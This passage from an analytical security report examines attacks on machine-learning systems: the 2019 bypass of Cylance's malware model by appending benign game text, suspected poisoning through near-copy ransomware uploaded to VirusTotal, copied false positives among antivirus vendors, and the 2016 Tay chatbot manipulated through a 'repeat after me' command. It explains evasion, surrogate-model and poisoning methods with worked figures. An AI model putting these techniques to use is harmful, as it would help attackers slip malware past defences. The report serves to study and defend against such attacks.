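| Cylance's internal test of "bypass creation" | CERT/CC | 50% |

The three figures between 84% and 88.54% probably come from the same 384 files. The highest corresponds to 340 files and 84% to about 322, so repeating the text got roughly 18 more files through. Repeating it also raised the average score, which was −920 before the change, +630 with one copy of the text and +750 with several. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* put the basic rate at "over 83%", and CERT's "approximately 85%" looks like a rounded version of the same result.

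Chance does not easily explain the gap between Cylance's 50% and the 88.54% measured on the 384 files. If those files had been a random sample of malware, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, and Cylance would have had to test very few files to get 50% by bad luck. The two sides more likely measured different things.

Cylance may have used other malware, or text from other programs. It may have tested the whole product, in which another component could stop a file that the model had passed. "Bypass creation success rate" could also mean the share of all attempts to create a bypass, including poor ones, that succeeded, whereas Skylight Cyber counted the files that got through using one successful method. CERT's note doesn't explain the phrase, so it is unclear from the note which of these applies.

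The difference matters little to an attacker, since CERT/CC concluded that finding a successful bypass would take little effort "either way". If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, the chance of at least one success in four attempts would be 1 − 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 94%. Real attempts are not independent, since a file that is still detected after one block of text is added may also be detected with another. But an attacker can test each altered file against a purchased copy of the product before using it, so failed attempts do the attacker little harm.

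The researchers used malware collections and their own machines, so their percentages don't estimate how often criminals got past the classifier. The published accounts identify no customer infected this way.

### The fix and the word "universal"

Within a day, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed that researchers had found a way around its anti-malware component and promised an automatic update. On 21 July, three days after the publication, the company announced that it had already fixed its cloud scoring and would update the software on customers' computers within days (BlackBerry Cylance, 2019).

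The company described three changes. It added checks to the parser, which extracts features, to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score. It changed the model to detect when certain features became "proportionally overweight", as happens when a file contains far more favourable text than a normal program of its kind. It also removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

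These changes go further than banning one game's text, the quick fix that Ashkenazy had predicted and said attackers would easily defeat. He told SearchSecurity that for a lasting solution, Cylance would have to choose its features differently, depend much less on text, retrain the model and test it thoroughly. Permeh expected retraining to be quick once he had the details. The company's speed supports his expectation, but Cylance did not say in its statements how much it retrained the model in those three days or how many harmless programs the new version blocked.

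Features that attackers can manipulate may still be useful. Text from a game, for example, helps a model recognise the game. Ashkenazy argued that the bias existed because Cylance had struggled with false alarms on games, so removing the bias could bring the false alarms back. The exception list may also need updating. Luan and colleagues note that files shift position when a vendor adds or removes features, and that the vendor may then have to redraw the regions around them.

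The company also denied that the bypass was "universal". It said the technique got past one component "in certain circumstances", and pointed to the product's other protections, which monitored memory and controlled scripts and external devices.

Skylight Cyber and Cylance used the word "universal" in different senses. Skylight Cyber meant a simple method that worked unchanged on almost any malicious program, whereas attackers usually reworked each file by hand. The tests support this description, since one block of text got most of the files past the model. The method did not work on every file, however, because the model still caught 44 of the 384 in the strongest version of the attack.

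Cylance mainly objected that a file could get past the model without getting past the product. The researchers had anticipated this and ran altered malware on virtual machines running CylancePROTECT. They reported that no other mechanism stopped it. Permeh told Vice that the product included signatures and fixed rules, but that the AI took precedence. This fits the researchers' result, although they did not say how many files they ran or which optional protections they had switched on.

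In September, BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported that SE Labs had altered samples of common malware with the original technique and some others, and that the updated CylancePROTECT detected all of them. The company had requested the test and did not say how many samples were used. The result is still better evidence than the company's own assurance, especially because SE Labs tried more than the published method.

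On 7 September, Ashkenazy and Zini wrote that the bypass still worked on Cylance's home edition. They had not been able to test the business edition, which was the only one SE Labs tested, so both reports can be true. But their finding about the home edition is hard to reconcile with Cylance's statement to CERT at the end of July that it had "fully remediated" the vulnerability and sent the patch to customers.

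### Publication without notice

Ashkenazy and Zini did not follow the usual practice of telling a vendor about a flaw privately and giving it time to prepare a fix before publishing. They told SearchSecurity that they "did not consider this to be a software vulnerability, rather a passive bypass". They wanted to challenge the idea that AI could protect a computer by itself, and had chosen Cylance because it was respected, relied heavily on AI and was easy to obtain. They left the game's name and the text out of their first report, and later gave Cylance the technical details.

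Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called the way the two Skylight researchers had published "completely irresponsible" and thought it had damaged their credibility. He added that giving the vendor notice also protects researchers from the suspicion that they want to profit from a fall in its share price, but he offered no evidence that these two had tried to. BlackBerry Cylance only encouraged researchers to approach it directly.

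The researchers were right to distinguish this flaw from a conventional vulnerability, which is usually a programming mistake, such as a missing check, that a programmer can correct. Here the software worked as designed, and the error was in what the model had learned. But the consequence for customers was the same. The product would let known malware through, and an attacker could exploit this before the vendor had a fix.

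The researchers reduced that risk by withholding the game's name, but their report still explained the weakness well enough for a skilled reader to search for suitable text. Their September update is harder to defend because it disclosed the game and the text while stating that the home edition was still vulnerable.

Official bodies treated the problem much like any other flaw. CERT published its note on 1 August. A day later CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued an alert, *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), directing administrators to the patch and the recommended workarounds. But CERT listed no CVE identifier, the standard number security staff use to track a vulnerability, whereas the leak of Proofpoint's scores received one the following year.

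The inconsistency reflects a wider uncertainty about how to handle flaws in machine learning. The two people who wrote the CERT note later took up the question with two colleagues in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020). They used thought experiments to examine what would happen if such flaws received CVE identifiers. They thought that this could open useful communication between machine learning researchers and the people who manage vulnerabilities, and introduce the researchers to the practical side of security.

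### Cylance's choices and the weakness of classifiers

Several of Cylance's decisions made the attack easier. The company put the complete model on customers' computers and included exact scores in the log. It let text strongly influence the scores and added an exception list whose entries had readable names. It also let the model's verdict override signatures and rules. Another vendor could avoid each of these decisions and still use machine learning.

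The attack exploited a general weakness of classifiers that rely on features unrelated to what a program does. In the training data, a game's text appears in harmless programs because malware authors have had no reason to include it. Once they have a reason, the text no longer indicates that a program is harmless, but the model still scores it as if it did. Martijn Grooten, the editor of Virus Bulletin, which tests antivirus products, was not surprised by the result, telling Vice, "This is how AI works."

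CERT/CC also attributed the exception list to "uncommon model design choices", but considered the model's heavy reliance on specific details an instance of a common weakness. It expected the patch to stop the particular text the researchers had used and to make similar tricks harder to find, but thought the features left in the model "almost certainly" gave attackers enough room for further manipulation.

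CERT had not tested the patched product. It reasoned by analogy from neural networks of similar structure, which researchers had deceived in face recognition and in vision systems for self-driving cars. The analogy is imperfect because an altered program, unlike an altered photograph, still has to run. CERT acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files limits attackers in the same way as the structure of other data, but it cited some evidence that network traffic, which also has to follow strict rules, remains relatively easy to disguise.

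It was also uncertain in 2019 how far the result applied to other antivirus products. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that this depended on how much weight a product gave to its model. He thought Symantec and Trend Micro relied on AI too little to be at risk. He suspected that a similar analysis might work on Deep Instinct's and Endgame's products, though the same trick probably would not. He and Zini had not tested any of these products. They had also wanted to examine CrowdStrike's product but found it harder to obtain.

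### Layered detection

Everyone involved recommended some form of layered detection, in which malware has to get past several different checks. Skylight Cyber suggested using machine learning mainly for unknown files and confirming its verdicts with older methods. CERT/CC advised organisations to have a mail server, web proxy or network monitor examine files before they reach a computer. It advised developers to keep signatures and rules alongside their models, and to test the models with public tools that generate deceptive inputs.

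The text added to malware in the Cylance case changed the model's score but left the malicious code intact. A signature for a distinctive piece of that code would have matched both before and after the change, but a signature for the complete file would have failed, since altering even one byte produces a different file.

Adding a second check helps more if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose a model misses 88.5% of a set of altered files and a second check misses 30%. If the failures are independent, both will miss 0.885 × 0.30, or about 27%. If the second check is another model that has learned to treat the same text as a sign that a file is safe, it will tend to miss the same files, and the combined rate may be close to 30%, the second check's rate on its own.

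Adding layers can also block more harmless programs. If each of two checks wrongly blocks one harmless program in a thousand, together they may block nearly two. Ashkenazy and Zini admitted that a combined product could not offer the rare updates and light use of a computer's resources that had made the pure AI approach attractive. The model also needs updates, and Permeh said that Cylance retrained about every six months. Retraining brings a different risk, because attackers may try to corrupt the files from which a detector learns.

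### Later evidence on defences

Hiding the model is an obvious response to Ashkenazy and Zini's attack. In the July 2026 version of ATLAS, MITRE warns that models on users' devices give attackers more opportunities, and suggests running them in the cloud. It recommends computing the features there too, so that attackers cannot study how a product converts a file into numbers. But antivirus software also needs to protect computers that are offline, and customers may not want to upload their files.

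Vendors still put models on devices. ATLAS includes an exercise from March 2025 in which the security company Skyld obtained white-box access to proprietary models in the Google Photos app for Android. This access resembles what Cylance's customers had, although the Google Photos models do not detect malware.

Keeping a model secret is not enough to protect it, however. PromptRiskDB reproduces a record of a 2021 exercise in which researchers attacked an antimalware model without having a copy of it. They trained a surrogate, calculated which changes to malicious files would make the surrogate less likely to flag them, and tried the changed files on the real target. Most evaded it and still contained the same malicious payload. This partly fills the gap in CERT's argument, because the researchers found suitable changes despite the need to keep the program working, and errors carried over from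 one malware model to another as they did between translation systems.

In another exercise in MITRE's data, testers attacked a model that detects traffic between infected computers and the criminals who control them. They first trained a surrogate detector on the headers of about 33 million harmless and 27 million malicious messages. The surrogate caught about 99% of malicious traffic and raised a false alarm for about 0.01% of harmless traffic. The testers then altered malicious messages, tried them on the target model and adjusted them until it classified them as harmless with more than 80% confidence. The surrogate's near-perfect results on ordinary test data did not show how easily a similar model could be deceived.

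The evasion took repeated attempts, which the owner of an online detector would have a chance to notice. MITRE now advises owners to check inputs before the model scores them and to watch for patterns of queries that suggest someone is searching for a weakness. Cylance added similar input checks to its parser, but monitoring queries would not have helped, because the researchers did all their testing on a copy they had bought.

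## Altered ransomware samples uploaded to VirusTotal

Antivirus companies retrain their detectors on new files. Many of these files come from VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file and see which of dozens of scanners flag it. In 2020 the antivirus company McAfee found that someone had uploaded many altered copies of one ransomware program, which locks victims' files until they pay. ATLAS lists the case as an incident called "VirusTotal Poisoning", but nobody has published evidence that a detector got worse. Earlier episodes, in which many scanners came to flag harmless files, are better documented.

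### How shared verdicts become training labels

When a user uploads a file, VirusTotal computes its hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and looks up the hash in a database of earlier scans. According to *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025), VirusTotal forwards files it has not seen before to 71 outside security companies and stores their verdicts for others to look up. It also sends files to companies whose scanners may have missed them, as the antivirus company ESET explained in *Kaspersky Virus Total and Unacceptable Shortcuts* (2010). A company can therefore get both a new file and its competitors' verdicts on it from VirusTotal.

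Most researchers use those opinions as training labels because millions of new malware samples appear each month and an expert may need hours to analyse one (Joyce, Raff and Nicholas, *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time*, 2022). VirusTotal itself doesn't decide whether a file is malicious, so they count it as malicious if at least a certain number of scanners, often four, flag it. To assign it to a family, a group of malicious programs with a common origin, they may use the name that most scanners give. *Maat* (2020), a study of Android apps, warns that a threshold that works well today may stop working when VirusTotal changes its set of scanners.

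Vendors also use one another's verdicts. In *On the way to better testing*, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky acknowledged that it and other vendors had for years scanned suspicious files with competitors' products. If ten of those products identify a file as a particular kind of malware, an analyst knows where to start. The practice becomes risky when an automated system adopts the verdict without anyone checking the file.

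### What McAfee found

McAfee's Advanced Threat Research team noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and traced it to many samples uploaded to VirusTotal within a short time. According to MITRE, the samples contained equivalent strings, their code was 74% to 98% similar, and they all had the same compile time. A compiler records this time in a program when it turns source code into an executable file. Criminals normally recompile their ransomware to release a new version, so the identical times suggest, but do not prove, that someone had altered a single finished program, because a forger can change the recorded time.

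The team then discovered that someone had used a public tool that rewrites a program's instructions while trying to preserve what they do. For example, it could replace an instruction that adds 2 to a number with two that each add 1. This changes the code but not the text, which would explain why only the code differed between samples. Every variant also has its own hash, so VirusTotal would treat it as a new file.

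Such rewriting can easily break a program, for example by moving an instruction that another part of the program refers to by its old location. MITRE writes in its summary only that the variants would not always run, but its list of steps states that most of them failed to run. Several vendors nevertheless began to classify the variants as part of the ransomware family.

Christiaan Beek of McAfee reported the case, but the record doesn't list the ransomware family, the vendors, the number of samples or any references. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023) repeats the description and adds nothing to it. There is no other public evidence.

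### How near-copies could change a model

A flood of similar files could distort a model even if every label were correct, because a model learns what is typical of a family from the examples it gets. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 genuine samples of the family. Feature A, a line of text, occurs in 100 of them, including the program that the uploader altered. Feature B, a piece of encryption code, occurs in 900. Each feature also occurs in 1% of all other files. A simple model could give each feature the weight

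w = ln(share of the family's files with the feature / share of other files with the feature)

and assign a file to the family if the weights of the features it contains add up to at least 4. Now suppose the vendor adds variants that all contain A, but in which the rewriting has made B unrecognisable.

| Variants added | Family samples with A | Weight of A | Family samples with B | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
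| 0 | 10% | 2.30 | 90% | 4.50 |
| 100 | 18% | 2.90 | 82% | 4.40 |
| 800 | 50% | 3.91 | 50% | 3.91 |
| 4,000 | 82% | 4.41 | 18% | 2.89 |

At first, the model recognises a genuine sample that contains only B. After about 650 variants, B's weight falls below 4 and the model misses such samples. After about 980, A's weight rises above 4 and the model starts assigning unrelated files to the family because they contain the same line of text. A hundred variants would not be enough to cause either error.

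The vendor can limit the effect by grouping similar files and keeping one from each group. If every pair of variants shares at least 74% of its code, a cut-off of 70% puts them all in one group and leaves a single file. A stricter cut-off of 90% might leave 80 of the 800 variants, which would lower B's weight only to 4.42, so the model would still recognise the genuine samples. Grouping by text would work better because the strings were equivalent, but a more careful attacker could vary the strings too.

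Removing duplicates also removes genuine data, because criminals release many near-identical versions of their own programs. If this cut the 1,000 genuine samples to 200 with the same mix of features, the 80 variants would make up 29% of the family's samples. B's weight would then be 4.16, which is still enough in this example, but by a smaller margin.

### Whether any model was poisoned

Two early versions of the record differ on what the uploads poisoned. In MITRE's *added VirusTotal case-study*, the last step poisons the models that identify the ransomware family. In *added VirusTotal case-study* by the contributor keithmanville (2020), submitted on 3 December, the samples poisoned the dataset that the models use. ATLAS has kept the dataset wording. This is the more cautious claim, since a dataset can contain unwanted files without making a model noticeably worse, but the record doesn't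 identify a dataset either.

The vendors' labels don't show that anyone trained a model on the variants. A scanner could have recognised the variants by their strings, using an ordinary signature. An existing model could have correctly matched them to the ransomware family because they resembled it, or a vendor could have copied a competitor's label.

The labels may have been correct. A broken copy of ransomware cannot lock anyone's files, but it still derives from ransomware, and blocking it does not harm customers. The uploads apparently distorted the number of reports, which is how McAfee noticed them. An analyst who relied on that number could have mistaken one person's uploads for an outbreak.

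Nobody knows who uploaded the files or why. The person may have wanted to corrupt training data, try out the tool, or check which variants the scanners would miss. A careful criminal had a reason to run such checks elsewhere, since VirusTotal shares the files it receives. ESET's *Man Myth Malware Multi-Scanning* (2011) had already described criminals' growing use of private laboratories to run them.

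A vendor could use its training records to help find out whether the variants had damaged its model. If the variants had entered the training data, the vendor could train the same model several times with them and several times without them, then test both sets of models on genuine samples of the family collected later, on other malware and on harmless programs. A difference in results larger than the normal variation between training runs would show that the variants had done damage. VirusTotal's submission records might show whether the files came from one account, though intent would be harder to establish. If McAfee published the hashes, outsiders could also look up which scanners had flagged the files.

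Without such evidence, the case passes none of the three tests set out at the start of the report. It may have affected a deployed model, involved a hostile uploader and harmed someone, but the record establishes none of this. The public could at least read the tweets that Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted after Twitter users corrupted it through conversation in 2016.

### Harmless files and copied verdicts

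There is much better evidence that a false verdict can spread through the industry. In 2009 a German computer magazine created a harmless file and asked Kaspersky to flag it as malicious. The magazine then uploaded the file to VirusTotal, and some months later more than 20 scanners flagged it.

Kaspersky repeated the experiment on a larger scale and presented the results to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. It created 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times. Ten days later, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten files Kaspersky had falsely detected. Kaspersky did not report how many scanners flagged the other ten, which would have shown how many of the alarms came from copying. It conceded that some of the alarms probably came from aggressive heuristics, rules of thumb for spotting new malware.

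Kaspersky blamed the way magazines tested antivirus products. Testers often used hundreds of thousands of files and could not check them all, so they relied partly on the verdicts of several scanners. If enough products flagged a harmless file, a product that correctly ignored it looked worse. Vendors therefore had a commercial reason to copy one another's mistakes, which made those mistakes look more credible.

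ESET, which was not among the companies that had flagged the files, thought the experiment exaggerated the problem. Several vendors had flagged only one or two of the ten files, and one had only marked them as suspicious in its online scanner. ESET also worried that the experiment had caused false alarms, since at least two products had apparently begun to flag an unrelated harmless program built with the same compiler and settings. It thought vendors should solve the problem by checking samples before adding detections, whatever kind of test the magazines used. A researcher from ESET and one from Kaspersky later wrote in *Cascading false positives*, published by Kaspersky, that they agreed on all major points and that VirusTotal was never meant for validating samples.

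An unplanned false alarm provides stronger evidence of copying. In March 2010 the antivirus company Panda Security released a harmless file that let customers test their connection to its servers. Panda's own product flagged the file on purpose. On 20 March Kaspersky flagged it too, but as Bredolab, an unrelated family of malware. According to Panda Security's *Automated False Positives*, five other scanners had also labelled it Bredolab by the end of the month, and more did so in April and May. One of them even included the same three letters Kaspersky had used to identify the exact variant.

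Several scanners might independently flag the same harmless file, but they are very unlikely to give it the same wrong name. Kaspersky, which had complained of copying two months earlier, was the source of this error and later removed the detection.

### The allegations against Kaspersky

In August 2015 Reuters reported that two anonymous former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of secretly tricking competitors, including Microsoft, AVG and Avast, into flagging harmless files. They said this had gone on for more than ten years and peaked between 2009 and 2013. Kaspersky had allegedly inserted malicious code into common software and sent the altered files to VirusTotal anonymously. Competitors' products would then learn to flag the altered file and, if the two were similar enough, the original as well.

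Eugene Kaspersky (2015), in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, called the accusations "complete nonsense". He said his company had been a victim of the same kind of attack. For several months in 2012, it had received slightly altered copies of the games platform Steam, the Chinese messaging program QQ and a Russian game service. Its systems correctly judged these copies malicious and stored them in a database. In November, after the real publishers released updates, the systems flagged the new files because they were very similar to the altered copies in the database.

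Microsoft had a similar problem in March 2013, when its antivirus product quarantined the code for a printer and many customers called to complain. Dennis Batchelder, who led its antimalware research, told Reuters he needed about six hours to discover the cause, which was that someone had added malicious code to a legitimate file. His team then found thousands of legitimate files altered in this way. Avast found altered network drivers. AVG's former technology chief said waves of bad samples came about four times a year for roughly four years and stopped after the company introduced special filters.

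These accounts make it likely that someone was deliberately feeding altered files to antivirus companies, but they don't show who. The former employees declined to describe any particular attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence connecting Kaspersky with the printer incident. Avast's chief operating officer suspected skilled malware writers. Kaspersky (2015) said that leading vendors met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the attacks, but the culprit remained unknown. When Reuters asked about leaked emails later in August 2015, the company again denied the campaign and said the emails might not be genuine (Kaspersky, 2015).

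The word "poisoning" fits the 2012 and 2013 incidents better than the ransomware uploads. Someone altered thousands of files in a way that exploited automated detection, deployed products gave wrong results, and customers lost access to working software. However, the published accounts describe comparing files with stored examples, and neither Kaspersky nor Microsoft said that a trained model was involved.

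Models can make the same mistake even when no attacker intends it. Trend Micro's *Adversarial Sample Generation* gives the example of malware that alters a standard Windows file. Some machine learning products raised more false alarms about the clean version after such altered files entered their training data. Trend Micro, an antivirus vendor, did not name the products.

### How far vendors follow one another

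Single files show that copying happens, but not how common it is. To measure this, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and modeling the label dynamics of online anti-malware engines*, rescanned about 14,000 files every day for more than a year and looked for scanners that changed their verdicts at similar times. According to Joyce and colleagues, Zhu and Shi's team found five groups of closely related scanners and concluded that copying was widespread.

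When scanners copy each other's verdicts, any rule that counts their votes becomes weaker, because extra scanners, like layered malware checks, help only if their errors are independent. If each of four scanners has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless file, the chance that all four flag it is one in 100 million when they decide independently, but one in 100 when three of them copy the fourth.

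Joyce and colleagues questioned how much of the agreement came from copying. They used about 25 million VirusTotal reports from May 2006 to May 2016, covering 93 scanners, and calculated for each pair

agreement = scans in which both gave the same verdict / scans in which both took part

They then tried to explain the resulting table D through direct links between scanners, such as copying, licensing or common ownership. Their method breaks the table into components:

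D = Σ<sub>k</sub> r<sub>k</sub>r<sub>k</sub><sup>T</sup>

using only the entries for pairs of different scanners. Each component r<sub>k</sub> gives every scanner a number of zero or more, and the product of two scanners' numbers is the part of their agreement that the component explains. If the numbers are 0.9 and 0.8, for example, the component explains 0.72, and a pair with an agreement of 0.85 has 0.13 left over. The procedure stops once a new component explains less than 0.1% of the whole table. Joyce and colleagues treat the remainder as the product of more complicated causes.

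Direct links explained less than earlier researchers had assumed, and the relationships between scanners changed a lot over time. Average agreement rose from 0.577 to 0.679 between January and February 2009, when 14 scanners left VirusTotal, but it also changed sharply at times when the set of scanners stayed the same.

This result does not refute Zhu and colleagues' finding, because Joyce and colleagues had only one report per file and could not see one scanner change its verdict after another. Two scanners may also agree because both are right. Zhu and colleagues' daily scans are better evidence of which scanners follow others. Joyce and colleagues' larger dataset shows that a list of related scanners soon goes out of date, and they recommend giving each scanner's vote a weight that changes over time.

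### Experiments with poisoned data and the available defences

Laboratory experiments confirm that a small number of bad samples can be enough to corrupt a malware classifier. In one, researchers added mislabeled malicious files, altered to deceive a classifier, to a public malware dataset. These files made up only 0.5% of the training data, but after retraining, the share of altered malware that evaded the classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. In another, researchers planted a trigger, a pattern that the model learned to associate with harmless files. With enough poisoned data, detection of malware containing the trigger fell from 99.23% to zero. This failure was more targeted than the general evasion of Cylance's model.

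Neither experiment reproduces what happened on VirusTotal, because the researchers chose both the files and the wrong labels, whereas the ransomware variants received the name of the family they came from. An attacker who relies on VirusTotal also has to get vendors to assign the wrong label, which is harder when the vendors check files themselves.

Vendors recommended such checks more often than any other defence. Boris Sharov, the head of the Russian antivirus company Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had once sent slightly modified harmless files to a testing laboratory. Seven products flagged them at first, and half of the products did so a week later, although Dr.Web itself had never flagged them. Sharov said a company that analysed every file for itself would never be fooled in this way. That is too confident, because the altered files of 2012 and 2013 did contain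 malicious code. An analyst would have been right to call them malicious, and the mistake occurred only later, when the product compared a clean file with one of them.

To catch that mistake, a vendor has to test each update against a large collection of clean software before releasing it. Sharov described such tests as part of any good antivirus product, but admitted that no company can collect every clean file. The publishers' updates that Kaspersky flagged in 2012 did not yet exist when the altered copies entered its database.

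Checking every file independently also takes a lot of work. In a comment on the same article, Kurt Wismer argued that sharing work among vendors makes sense only if they trust one another's results, and that files from a competitor are less likely to be mislabelled than files from almost any other source. A vendor can keep much of the benefit of sharing by using a competitor's verdicts to decide which files to examine first, while requiring separate evidence before using those verdicts as training labels.

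## Microsoft's chatbot Tay, 2016

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated the slang of an American teenager. The company took it offline about 16 hours later, after Twitter users had got it to post racist and sexist messages. This campaign had visible results, unlike the ransomware uploads. But Microsoft never published Tay's design, and people who studied the tweets disagree about whether the users changed what the bot had learned or only told it what to say.

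### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft built Tay to entertain 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States and to research "conversational understanding", as Reuters' *Microsoft's AI Twitter bot goes dark after racist, sexist tweets* (2016) reported. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers trained it on anonymised public data and on material by professional comedians. They expected it to learn more language from the people who talked to it.

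Tay posted its first tweet at 8:14 a.m. on Wednesday, New York time, and its sign-off at 12:20 a.m. on Thursday, according to the tweets' identification numbers, which encode the time of posting. TechCabal's *Microsoft created an AI bot* (2016) reproduced a link containing the first number, and Reuters reproduced the second. In between, the account posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), which averages about 100 a minute.

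Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student at George Mason University, reconstructed the campaign on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). A thread about Tay opened at 11:00 a.m. on a section of the anonymous message board 4chan whose users enjoy provoking people. For almost six hours, users baited the bot more or less at random. At 4:50 p.m. a Twitter user discovered by accident that Tay would repeat any text after the words "repeat after me", and five minutes later someone posted instructions on the board. Thomas did not give a time zone, so these times may not match the tweets' timestamps.

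Microsoft deleted many of the tweets and blocked users who had provoked them, according to Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*. Microsoft's explanation then changed. In one statement on Thursday, it said that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns". In another, it blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On Friday Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and wrote that the attackers had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He took responsibility for a "critical oversight" but did not say what the vulnerability was.

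Lee promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, the company accidentally put the bot back on Twitter during a test on 30 March and had to shut it down again.

### Dictation and learning

A repeat command is a fixed rule that a programmer writes. The software copies whatever follows the command into its reply, and this doesn't change its answers to other users.

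Learning from conversations changes later replies. *TayAndYou*, an essay on the website Smerity.com, gives the example of Mark V. Shaney, a 1984 program that posted on the discussion network Usenet. It picked each word according to how often that word had followed the preceding ones in its training text:

P(next word | preceding words) = times the next word followed those words / times those words occurred

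Suppose "my neighbours are" occurs 1,000 times in a chatbot's data and is followed by an insult 10 times, so the chance of the insult is 1%. Users then send 500 messages that complete the phrase with the insult, and the chatbot adds them to its data. The chance rises to 510/1,500, or 34%, even in replies to people who sent none of those messages. Tay probably used a more complex model, but frequent examples influence such models too.

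Most of the evidence about Tay concerns the repeat command. A security blogger who had analysed tens of thousands of the tweets wrote in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) that the cause was "almost always dictation". He added that attackers took screenshots of only the last step, so the remark looked spontaneous. However, he published only a small, non-random sample. The Verge, which also searched the tweets, wrote more cautiously that "many" of the nastiest ones were copies and that some of the stranger ones had come unprompted. None of these accounts includes a count, so the share of tweets produced by each mechanism is unknown.

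Tay's best-known unprompted reply was to someone who asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum treated this as proof that the bot had absorbed the trolls' language. Thomas considered it a typical error of a program that strings together related words from a large body of text.

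*TayAndYou* offers another explanation: the training data was already toxic before launch. One apparently witty reply duplicated a tweet from a month earlier, and the essay suggests that many of the worst replies had similar origins. It also argues that Tay may not have learned from its users at all. This is speculation about an unpublished system, and old material in some replies doesn't rule out learning in others. But because the offensive material may predate the launch, an unprompted offensive tweet is weak evidence of poisoning. Better evidence would be a phrase, absent from older tweets, that users taught Tay on launch day and that Tay later used with someone who hadn't taught it the phrase. None of these accounts gives such an example.

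Microsoft's descriptions of how Tay learned are also ambiguous. On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. A developer similarly told BuzzFeed that the more you talked to Tay, the better it could speak to *you* (quoted in Walker 2016). If Tay adapted only to each individual, one user's abuse would not have affected its conversations with others. The computer scientist Kristian Hammond, in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), instead described a system that used users' text in both personal replies and public tweets, but he cited no technical documentation.

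The ATLAS record combines the two mechanisms. According to PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, which reproduces it, users skewed Tay's dataset with the repeat command, and the bot then used the same language unprompted with innocent people. Thomas had first written that Tay reused repeated text in later replies, but he withdrew the claim when he could find no evidence for it. MITRE's early case list did not mention the command and attributed the poisoning to the feedback loop between Tay and its users.

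Nobody outside Microsoft established where the command came from. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas pointed to similar rules in ALICE, a free chatbot library, and inferred that Microsoft had used the library and forgotten to remove the rules. His own test only partly supported this, because the public version of ALICE answered "repeat after me" with three dots and echoed text only after a different phrase. The flyingpenguin post called the analysis "scientific proof", although Thomas had no access to Tay's code and acknowledged that he might be wrong.

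### Why the case counts as an attack on integrity

The users made Tay produce outputs that Microsoft did not want, which is a failure of integrity. Tay kept posting until Microsoft switched it off in response to the damage, so the users did not themselves make it unavailable.

This classification holds even if dictation explains nearly everything, but "poisoning" would then be the wrong label, because a command that copies text leaves the training data and the model unchanged. The users would have exploited an ordinary software rule running alongside a machine learning model.

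Some critics blamed Microsoft's design more than the users. Thomas thought proper testing before release would have found the command. Zoë Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of online abuse, argued that a bot that learns to speak on Twitter will naturally learn abusive language. IEEE Spectrum reports her view that any designer who doesn't ask how a product could hurt someone has failed.

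Microsoft also had warnings from earlier bots. NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay* describes Bot or Not?, a 2014 game with a bot that learned from its conversations and began to misbehave after the game became popular on Reddit. Thomas quotes another developer whose chatbot turned "casually racist" a day or two after he activated it. He used his logs to trace the problem to a single vitriolic person. The bot improved over the following months but still made an occasional racist remark. If his diagnosis was right, one person can corrupt a bot that learns, even without a repeat command.

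Microsoft deserves criticism for not preventing the abuse, but the 4chan threads show that the abuse was deliberate. The bot was in public use, and *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) reports that some of the messages attacked real people, including a prominent game developer. Tay therefore passes the tests for intent and harm more clearly than most early cases, though it may fail the test of whether the target was a model.

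### XiaoIce as a precedent

Lee explained that Microsoft had been encouraged by XiaoIce, a chatbot it had released in China in 2014. About 40 million people were using XiaoIce, and Microsoft wanted to know whether a similar bot would be as captivating in "a radically different cultural environment".

According to Motherboard, XiaoIce had never faced the kind of abuse that Tay did. Microsoft could therefore learn from XiaoIce how popular a chatbot might become, but very little about how one would behave when thousands of people tried to corrupt it.

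People also used the two bots differently. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a New York Times report that young Chinese often turned to XiaoIce when they were heartbroken or had lost a job. Someone looking for comfort has little reason to sabotage the conversation, whereas a person who got Tay to say something outrageous could show it off publicly on Twitter. The contrast is incomplete, because XiaoIce also talked to people on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Lee did not say whether XiaoIce had a repeat command, how it learned or what it filtered, so outsiders can't tell how much of its better record came from its users and how much from its design.

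### Safeguards

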